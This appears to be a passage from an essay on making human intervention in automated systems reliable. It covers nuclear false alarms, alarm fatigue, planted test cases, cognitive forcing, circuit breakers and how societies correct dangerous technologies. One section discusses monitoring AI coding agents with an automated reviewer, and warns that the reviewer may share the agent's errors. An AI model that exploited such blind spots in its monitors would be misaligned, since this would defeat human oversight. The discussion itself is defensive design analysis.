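A record without launches is less informative than it looks, because survivors can't observe the failure that would have killed them. If 1,000 planets each ran a 4.5 percent annual risk of an accidental war that left no historians, about 48 would still have historians after 66 years, all of whom would report a perfect safety record. If the annual risk were 0.1 percent instead, about 936 planets would still have historians, and they would report the same record.

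People disagree about how far to discount the record for this reason. A historian chosen at random from all these planets would probably live on one of the safer ones, so being alive to write history is some evidence that the risk was low. A real nuclear war might also leave many survivors, who would remember how it started. The problem is smaller for the conference counts, because a president who joined a conference about a false attack would most likely have found out that it was false, and people would be around to record the call. Near misses and minor failures are therefore better evidence than the absence of war.

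### Alarms in quiet times

Most of the known alarms came when nobody expected an attack. Relations between Washington and Moscow were poor in 1979 and 1980, but the two were not in a military confrontation, so an officer had good reason to suspect a computer error before a real attack.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain pattern on the screen is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the pattern raises it to about one in 1,000 by Bayes' rule, and the officer should doubt the screen. In a severe crisis, when the chance was already one in 100, the same pattern raises it to about 91 percent, so an officer with equally good judgment would believe a false alarm.

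An independent check is most valuable in such a crisis. If the satellites and radars would miss only one real attack in 10,000 and they detect nothing, the probability falls from 91 percent back to about one in 1,000. An officer who dismisses alarms because attacks are unlikely loses this protection against false alarms once an attack becomes likely, but one who compares the sensors keeps most of it.

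A few false alarms came during tense periods. Some occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive, though some of those remained almost unknown for years. Petrov's alarm came when some Soviet leaders believed that the United States might be preparing a first strike. None of these alarms led to nuclear war, but there were few of them. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a crisis or with Soviet missile tests.

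### Recognizing a real attack

Every alarm in this record was false, so the record does not show whether officers would recognize a real attack. The closest case was in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a submarine exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors detected real launches and the officers correctly concluded that they were harmless, but the right response was again to do nothing.

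Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had decided that the June data were false, and they asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data like this. An enemy might even send false data on purpose. Podvig objects that training officers to expect such a trick, so that they don't miss a real attack, may make it harder for them to dismiss an ordinary fault.

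Frequent alarms probably made people more likely to miss a real attack. In the first half of 1980, the command posts held about 12 routine conferences a day. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser on Soviet affairs at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me." In June, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

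How much it would matter to miss a real attack depends on whether the country could still retaliate. Kimball argues that the United States and Russia don't need to launch before missiles land, because enough of their weapons would survive even a massive attack. If so, an officer could doubt a real warning for half an hour without preventing retaliation. But someone must also be left to give the order, and Odom was less confident of that. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he told Brzezinski in 1980 that the nation's top leaders might not survive a strike on the command system. He wanted a system that could survive such an attack, so that a president would not have to decide in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

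## Designs that make intervention more reliable

The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command could have recognized the false warnings of June 1980 by checking the sensor data, but had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. The repairs that followed gave officers better evidence and a reason to check it.

### Independent checks

One of the main changes Hart and Goldwater list is that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare the warning from NORAD with data coming directly from the satellites and radars. This helps with the second condition, judging rightly, but it takes time, which is scarce when missiles may be on their way.

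NORAD also redesigned its test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning and reported only the state of the communication lines. If the equipment sent a message with missile numbers, an alarm would sound in NORAD's own command post. A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending to the other posts, and new programs checked that each message went out as it had come in. These changes help staff notice errors. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, concluded that the changes should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980.

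A second check adds much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Let m be the chance that each check fails, and s the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting both. Then, approximately,

P(both fail) = s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²

If each check fails once in 100 times, the pair performs as follows.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checks fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 10,000 |
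| 10% | 1 time in 925 |
| 50% | 1 time in 199 |
| 90% | 1 time in 111 |

In the last row, the second check adds almost no protection. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the common cause makes them all fail together. If 10 percent of failures have a common cause, no number of checks can reduce the risk below one in 1,000.

Two people can also fail for the same reason. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites laboratory research in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first. If both radiologists miss a tumor, they don't disagree, so the third isn't consulted.

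### Fewer and better-ranked alarms

Hospitals have tried to help nurses notice real emergencies by removing alarms that need no action. One method is to relax the limits that trigger them. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of such efforts, describes an American study that adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15 percent. The change reduced alarms that needed no action by 43 percent without compromising patient safety.

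Another method is to delay alarms, since many problems correct themselves. *An investigation of sound levels on intensive care units* cites a 2009 study in which only 23 percent of alarms were effective. That study estimated that a 19-second delay would eliminate 67 percent of the ignored and ineffective alarms. If the delay removed no effective alarms, nearly half of those remaining would be effective. But on a ward where 1 percent of alarms need action, the same delay would raise that share to only about 3 percent, and nurses would still have good reason to doubt each alarm.

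The delay also gives staff 19 fewer seconds to respond in every real emergency, and wider alarm limits mean a later warning. Hospitals therefore need to measure patient outcomes as well as the number of alarms. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, set out to halve the number of brief oxygen alarms in a newborn intensive care unit that had 14 per patient per hour. They also tracked how long the babies' oxygen levels stayed within the target range.

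The evidence on training nurses to manage alarms is harder to interpret. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, false alarms fell from 79.5 percent of 694 recorded alarms before the training to 48.9 percent of 522 afterward. But those figures also imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Such a large rise suggests that the patients were different, though better settings may also have caught some events that the old ones missed. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in another intensive care unit.

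Nurses can often tailor alarm limits to each patient to reduce the number of alarms, but Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) note in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* that nurses may not do so because of competing demands and alarm fatigue.

Ranking alarms by urgency can help even if their number stays the same. In a study that measured sound levels, intensive care staff said some alerts were out of proportion to their urgency. Loud sounds then continued while the staff dealt with more pressing needs.

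### Planted test cases

When people have to search for a danger without an alarm, designers can help them notice it by planting fake ones, which make the danger seem more common. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one artificial baggage search that Chen and Howe cite, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for this effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one increased detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. To test that remedy, they had participants search 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, and interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 bags. Half the bags in each burst contained a target, and participants learned whether they had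 answered correctly. They then missed no more targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms.

Later studies of professional baggage screeners and cervical cancer screening specialists found that bursts also made them better at telling targets from harmless images. Chen and Howe did not clearly find this improvement in their experiments, which tested people of student age rather than radiologists and used simple shapes in place of tumors. They replaced the second reader with extra images that always contained a target, so that 44 percent of all images had one. Compared with double reading, hits and false alarms both went up, and sensitivity stayed about the same.

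The benefit of planting may therefore be smaller than a count of dangers caught suggests, because someone has to investigate the extra false alarms.

Airports routinely use planted cases. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, and screeners get immediate feedback after reporting one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to plant an image in 2.9 percent of bags.

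Planted images also provide a measure of screeners' performance. In 1,184 covert tests, auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items past X-ray screeners, who caught 79 percent of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching the real item. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without planted images, so their results show that the method can identify weak screeners but not how much it improves detection.

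Such scores could not separate good screeners from weak ones even moderately well until each screener had seen roughly 100 to 200 planted images. If 2.9 percent of bags contain a planted image, a screener must check about 3,450 bags to see 100. A developer who reviewed 200 requests a day from a coding agent would need about 17 days to see 100 planted requests at the same rate.

Screeners found a larger share of planted items than of real ones, probably because some of the images look artificial. Screeners may also score higher because they recognize images that the airport has not replaced often enough. A more dangerous side effect is that a screener who reports a suspicious object and learns that it was not planted may assume that the bag is safe, when in fact it needs to be searched. Covert tests with real objects help to counter that habit.

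Planting simulated attacks is harder to justify on live nuclear warning screens, because officers who expected tests might dismiss a real attack as another test. After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD built a separate facility for testing software, to keep test data out of the live system.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Someone who sees a machine's answer first may never form their own opinion. Cognitive forcing is a design that makes the person think the decision through, for example with a checklist or a required pause before a diagnosis. It is meant to improve judgment, the second condition.

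Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The table shows how well participants identified the right ingredient.

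| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that they corrected. But people without the AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong, so its errors still made people's decisions worse.

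Overall accuracy barely changed, so if forcing helped on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, it must have hurt on some of the others. The averages imply that accuracy on those other meals fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing therefore gains little unless accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones.

People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an employer who adopts cognitive forcing may face pressure to remove it. The designs benefited people who enjoy mental effort more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can add to mental load and lower trust.

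Committing to an answer before seeing an AI system's can make people reluctant to change it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved puzzles and then saw an AI system's answers. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after the researchers accounted for which answers were right. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people were slow to change their minds after advice from an AI, and that they responded differently depending on whether the advice confirmed what they already thought. A person who judges first is a more independent check on the AI, but may also be slower to accept its answer when it is right.

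### Automatic pauses

Several of these remedies use up time, but an automatic pause gives people more of it, which helps with the third condition. The best-known example comes from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

The futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC) explained the crash in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its summary. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them, often to one another. This raised the volume,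 so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28 p.m., the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers detected that a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push it down further, and stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter new orders. In the three minutes after trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), the testimony of the chief executive of the exchange's parent company.

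Donohue had an interest in praising the exchange's software, but the timing supports his claim. Prices began to recover while the mutual fund's program was still selling, which it did until about 2:51, so the recovery did not start because the original seller had stopped. The pause apparently gave buyers time to return. But this is one case, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause.

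A five-second pause is too short for a person to work out why a market is collapsing. The pause worked by letting buy orders accumulate, many of them probably from computers. People needed much longer to check that their data and systems were sound, and most share prices did not return to normal until about 3:00.

Individual shares had no equivalent pause across all exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. To be effective, a pause has to cover every route by which the harmful action can continue.

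Pauses can also cause damage when many systems use them at once. Trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop after extreme price movements so that staff could assess the risk. This protected each firm, but it removed buyers from the market just as others were trying to sell. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reports critics' concern that traders may be even more eager to sell when a trading halt ends.

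In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The rule required other exchanges to stop trading the share too. The exchanges had also limited the damage from the May 6 crash by canceling more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 percent above or below pre-crash prices. When people can undo an action, they can still intervene effectively after it is too late to prevent it.

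### Defaults when nobody answers

When a system pauses for a person, its designer must decide what happens if nobody responds. A safe default is an action that does little harm if the person is absent, confused or too slow. It protects against people failing to notice or respond in time, but not against a wrong answer. In Austin, the car's default was to stay behind the line, but the remote assistant's mistaken "No" allowed it to proceed.

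Doing nothing is often the best default, but sometimes it is the dangerous choice.

| Situation | Possible default | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent asks to delete files | Keep the files | The work stops until someone answers |
| A hospital ventilator loses a sensor reading | Continue at the last safe settings and sound an alarm | The settings may no longer suit the patient |
| A command post receives an unconfirmed missile warning | Start the bombers' engines but keep them on the ground | The other side may see this and start its own alert |
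| An air-defense crew sees what may be an incoming missile | None that is clearly safe | Holding fire may kill the people below, and firing may destroy an airliner |

Stopping the ventilator would be much worse than letting it carry on. Starting the bombers' engines was a middle course, which Hart and Goldwater considered prudent even after two false alarms.

The air-defense crew has no such middle course once the missile is close. Suppose that holding fire would cost 100 lives if the object is a missile, and firing would cost 200 if it is an airliner. If p is the chance that it is a missile, firing costs fewer lives on average when

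p × 100 > (1 − p) × 200

or when p is greater than two-thirds. A fixed default will therefore be wrong in some settings, as the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq suggest. Someone has to change the default when the base rate changes, and that person may fail to notice that it has.

### Handing routine review to a second machine

Many systems produce more decisions than people can check properly. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and a reviewer has 400 minutes to check them. Checking every action would leave 2.4 seconds for each. If a second automated system reviews the routine actions, the person can spend 20 minutes on each irreversible one.

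This could give the person less to watch, more information to judge with and more time. A machine also doesn't tire, and in the test with 1,053 professional testers, an automated classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The capacity model also supports this design, provided that the system choosing what to escalate can identify harmless actions.

The plan depends on recognizing which decisions are irreversible. That is easy for a missile launch but harder for a routine-looking command that may delete the only copy of something. A cautious rule would also refer an action to a person when the automated reviewer cannot predict its effects, although too many referrals would overload people again.

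The two systems may also share errors. If developers trained both on similar data, the reviewer may misjudge the same commands as the agent. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of dangerous commands in a general test may therefore catch far fewer of those that this agent is likely to issue. Using a reviewer from another developer, or giving it evidence that the agent did not supply, should reduce the number of shared errors.

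The other objection is that people lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. A reviewer who sees only 20 decisions a day, nearly all of them sound, may start approving them by habit, and will have little experience of the routine work that produces the rare cases. An organization can have people review a random sample of the actions the machine has cleared. This keeps them in practice and may reveal errors, but it is a slow way to measure rare errors. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 cleared actions and find none dangerous to be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous.

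Planting dangerous cases is quicker. If an organization plants 100 and the automated reviewer catches 89, the reviewer probably catches between about 81 and 94 percent of cases of that kind. The organization can also send planted cases to the human reviewer, so that dangerous cases seem less rare. But planted cases test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

NORAD had this problem with one of its own automated checks. After the false alarm of June 3, 1980, it modified its software to recognize the error if it recurred. When a similar error occurred on June 6, the modified program did not immediately identify it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This removed some of the displays that its staff used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts also began keeping special telephone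 lines open at all times so that officers could quickly ask one another what they were seeing.

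## How societies have corrected dangerous technologies

NORAD repaired its warning system only after false alarms had revealed the faults. Many people trust this kind of gradual correction to make up for what operators miss. Set out in full, this fallback argument has five premises:

1. Failures come small before they come large.
2. People see the small failures.
3. Someone finds their cause.
4. Those with the power to change the technology do so.
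5. They do so before the harm is irreversible.

Therefore a society avoids technological catastrophe, even if its operators often fail.

The conclusion would still hold if a technology killed thousands of people a year for decades, as long as someone changed course before the damage became catastrophic and permanent.

### Popper, Lindblom and small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended gradual reform by "piecemeal engineers", who change one institution at a time, compare the result with what they expected, and correct what went wrong. He opposed "utopian engineers", who rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. They learn little from mistakes because they change everything at once and can't tell which change caused which result. Popper wanted reformers to choose small steps deliberately, so that failures would stay small and their causes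 would be easier to find.

*The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an official who has to set policy on inflation. In theory, the official would rank every relevant value and then rate every possible policy against the ranking. Lindblom, a political scientist, thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. Officials instead compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and adjust it. According to *Muddling Through*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Utah, officials using the theoretical method settle their values before they analyze policies, while those who muddle through do both together.

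Lindblom also relied on the groups a policy affects. He expected them to keep adjusting to one another and so prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. This requires the people who are harmed to have some influence.

Both arguments are strongest when a small step has small effects. In the 1920s, refiners began adding less than a teaspoon of a lead compound to each gallon of gasoline. Over the following decades, this minor change exposed most people in industrial countries to lead.

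### Why the feared disasters had not happened

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why the United States had escaped disaster despite dire warnings about toxic chemicals, nuclear power and gene splicing. They expected to find that the government had bungled, but found "a surprisingly intelligent process". They also considered other explanations, such as luck or harm that had not yet emerged.

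Farmers' experience with pesticides shows how societies could correct a dangerous technology. In the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that sprays were killing their bees. Fruit growers needed the bees for pollination, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling them to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, which the growers quickly began to do.

Growers were much slower to deal with arsenic on the fruit itself. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears, some with over 20 times the residue accepted in world trade. Federal officials spent a decade trying to educate growers but had little success. Then a British family fell ill from American apples, and Britain threatened an embargo. Exporters reduced the arsenic, but fruit for Americans remained more contaminated because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress. Growers knew about both problems but acted promptly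 only on the one that hurt their own business.

Morone and Woodhouse concluded that ordinary trial and error works only when people can bear the errors and learn of them fairly promptly. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT, however, took about 25 years to accumulate. Where these conditions don't hold, regulators have to limit the possible damage, err on the side of caution, test for dangers in advance, decide which risks to study first, and prepare to learn from mistakes.

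The regulation of gene splicing came closest to this ideal. In the 1970s, regulators prohibited the riskiest experiments and required stricter containment for the more dangerous of the rest. Researchers then tested some of the worst cases, and regulators relaxed the rules as the results came in. The problem was unusually easy because researchers could contain and test bacteria in a laboratory, which they can't do with the atmosphere.

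The good record also depends on which cases are included. Morone and Woodhouse left out weapons and studied only the United States, so their record excludes the 1984 chemical leak in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. In *And Grappling With Its Risks*, Lowrance reviewed their book against the background of Bhopal and two disasters of 1986, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

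### Four corrections compared

The dates in the table involve some judgment, especially about when experts accepted the proof.

| | First warning | Accepted proof | Binding action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner | January 1954 | October 1954 | April 1954 | Redesigned plane in service in 1958 |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 | Around 2066 over Antarctica (forecast) |
| Leaded gasoline | 1922 | 1970s | 1973 in the US, 2021 in the last country | US blood lead down 78 percent by about 1990 |
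| Asbestos | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955 to 1960 for cancers | 1931 for British factory dust, 1999 for a full British ban | Deaths continue |

The Comet was the first jet airliner. On January 10, 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet flights, made dozens of changes without knowing what had caused the crash, and resumed service in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. Britain withdrew the plane's certificate of airworthiness within days. Engineers then put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue.

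All five premises held, although finding the cause took a second crash. The Boeing 737 MAX followed the same pattern 64 years later. After its first crash, pilots received new instructions and airlines kept flying the plane. Even so, aviation's long record is the best evidence for gradual correction. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about a 39-fold improvement. Crashes are hard to overlook, they usually leave wreckage to examine, and a regulator can ground a suspect plane without endangering anyone.

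Damage to the ozone layer is much harder to see. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on this theory, but other uses grew. According to Morone and Woodhouse, worldwide releases of ozone-destroying chemicals had returned to their earlier level by the mid-1980s, though the damage might be somewhat less than scientists had first expected.

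In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An American satellite had recorded the same low readings, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs. A scientific panel confirmed the following March that chlorine from these chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

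The first premise failed in this case, because no smaller holes had appeared as a warning before the large one. People had time to act because chemists had predicted the danger before anyone observed it. People were also lucky, because industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine, as Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 lecture. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen thought it could have caused a hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

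Leaded gasoline caused small failures early, and people saw them. Scientists warned the US Public Health Service in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped in 1925 while a government committee investigated, but in 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further study, and the industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades.

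Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading medical expert, held that lead was harmless below a certain level. Genus and Stirling describe a "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, and note that Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken safety limit. The poisoned refinery workers had obvious symptoms, but millions of children each permanently lost a little intelligence, which was not noticeable in any single child. The third and fourth premises therefore failed for about 50 years, and the second failed for the general public.

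Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers it examined, and Britain introduced dust rules the next year. Those rules covered factories that processed asbestos but not most of the builders and shipyard workers who used it. Researchers established the link to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. World production kept rising until about 1977.

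Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, so people saw the harm late and deaths continued long after the correction. Great Britain recorded 153 deaths from it in 1968 and about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. The late discovery explains only part of the delay, because Britain took 39 years to ban asbestos completely after researchers had linked it to both lung cancer and mesothelioma.

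In both successful cases, governments acted before they had proof. Britain grounded the Comet while its engineers were still looking for the cause, and governments signed the ozone treaty six months before the panel's report. For leaded gasoline, the 1926 committee would not support a ban until critics proved harm. By the 1970s the burden of proof had shifted, and in 1976 a US appeals court upheld limits on lead, ruling that the regulator could act on a significant risk.

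### Control that comes too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that such delays have a general cause. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that many effects become evident only once people have built the technology, spread it widely and come to depend on it.

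Collingridge offered remedies as well as a dilemma, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers mostly cite the dilemma. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct quickly and cheaply, which usually means many small units rather than a few huge ones. A simple formula captures the idea:

cost of a mistake = h × R + K

where h is the harm per year, R is the response time in years, and K is the cost of putting the mistake right. Suppose a faulty type of power plant does $100 million of harm a year. If the owner can replace a group of small plants in two years for $200 million, the mistake costs $400 million. If a single giant plant takes ten years and $3 billion to replace, the mistake costs $4 billion. With a 10 percent chance that the design is faulty, the giant plant would have to be at least $360 million cheaper to build and run to justify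 the risk. These figures are invented, but large plants often do save money, so flexibility has a price.

The ozone case suggests that late control can be quick. CFCs were in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam by the 1980s, yet rich countries had stopped producing almost all of them by 1996. The few companies that made them could sell substitutes. Leaded gasoline had fewer defenders once American carmakers adopted catalytic converters to clean exhaust gases, because lead ruins the converters. How entrenched a technology becomes therefore depends on whether someone has an alternative and a reason to sell it. Collingridge's advice is harder to follow when a technology is new, because nobody may know yet which version will be easy to change.

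### Trial and error as a source of safety

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to societies waiting for proof of safety. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that nobody can identify most dangers in advance, and that people learn to be safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A rule against any trial that might go wrong also prevents trials that would have reduced existing dangers. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm, and thought it came mainly from wealth and knowledge gained from past trials.

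Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as sulfur dioxide, which could poison a family if the refrigerator leaked. Banning CFCs until someone proved them harmless would have kept the older gases in people's kitchens, and no test available in 1930 would have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

Precautions also cost money that could save lives elsewhere. Morone and Woodhouse cite estimates of about $140,000 per life saved through highway safety programs and $3 billion per life saved through one device for nuclear reactors. At those rates, the money that saves one life at a reactor could save over 21,000 on the roads, though cheap ways to make roads safer would run out long before that. They also report Wildavsky's advice that nuclear regulators should demand fewer design changes.

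A society has to survive an error to learn from it. Wildavsky's case for trial and error is persuasive for a refrigerator or a medicine, whose failures usually harm a limited number of people and leave others to investigate, but it is much weaker where a single error could be unbearable. Morone and Woodhouse would keep trial and error but first make errors bearable, for instance by containing the possible damage. They admit that no formula can settle the remaining disagreement about how cautious to be.

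### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow is the best-known critic of the argument's first premise. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents because of two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision.

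In a system with both features, several trivial faults can combine into a disaster within minutes. Each fault may have been harmless every time before, so investigators had little reason to worry about it. Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

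However, a smaller failure had preceded the one at Three Mile Island. Morone and Woodhouse report that a similar problem had occurred several years earlier at another reactor, Davis-Besse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the information, but apparently among so many other reports that nobody recognized its importance. The regulator had much the same difficulty as a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms.

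Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organizations that seemed to disprove Perrow's pessimism, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Members of this high-reliability school observed that these organizations put safety first, duplicate important functions, train constantly, let the people closest to a problem act on it, and learn from near misses. If they are right, good management can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

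Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both sides. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which Perrow ranked much lower, has been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that knowing how often accidents happened might have influenced the classification.

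The high-reliability researchers may have chosen easier cases than they thought. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the particular design, because engineers can often choose how complex and how tightly coupled a system will be. This is a convincing criticism of Perrow's claim about whole industries, but it doesn't refute the warning about tight coupling, since controllers relied on the space between planes to correct mistakes.

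### Sagan's test of nuclear command

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the organizations that controlled American nuclear weapons. These organizations had highly professional staff and strong civilian control, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so they seemed likely to support the high-reliability school. If that school was right, the archives should have shown that commanders found and fixed the cause of each close call.

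Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody seems to have considered how this might look to the Soviet Union. In Montana, officers altered their missiles so they could launch them independently, and someone later changed the evidence to hide this from investigators. NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack, and officers discovered this only after the expected explosion did not happen.

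Commanders did not change the relevant procedures after any of the three incidents. SAC repeated many of the risky operations during the nuclear alert of October 1973, and simulated data got onto NORAD's live screens again in 1979, 17 years after the Tampa report. NORAD built a separate test facility only after this second false alarm.

Extra safeguards could also create new dangers. The US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a bomber flying over the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a broken link. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, SAC would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at the same time, which would have looked much like an attack.

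Sagan attributes the lack of learning largely to politics. After an accident, leaders have an incentive to blame a low-level operator because doing so protects them, and firing someone usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents. A strong organizational culture, which the high-reliability school recommends, can make learning even harder if members value the organization's reputation more than criticism. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, Sagan adds that members' narrow interests limit what an organization learns from near-accidents as well as accidents.

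A near miss can even make people more confident. *High reliability organizations* recounts that before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA managers dismissed a foam strike during its launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before without causing a disaster, so the strike seemed routine.

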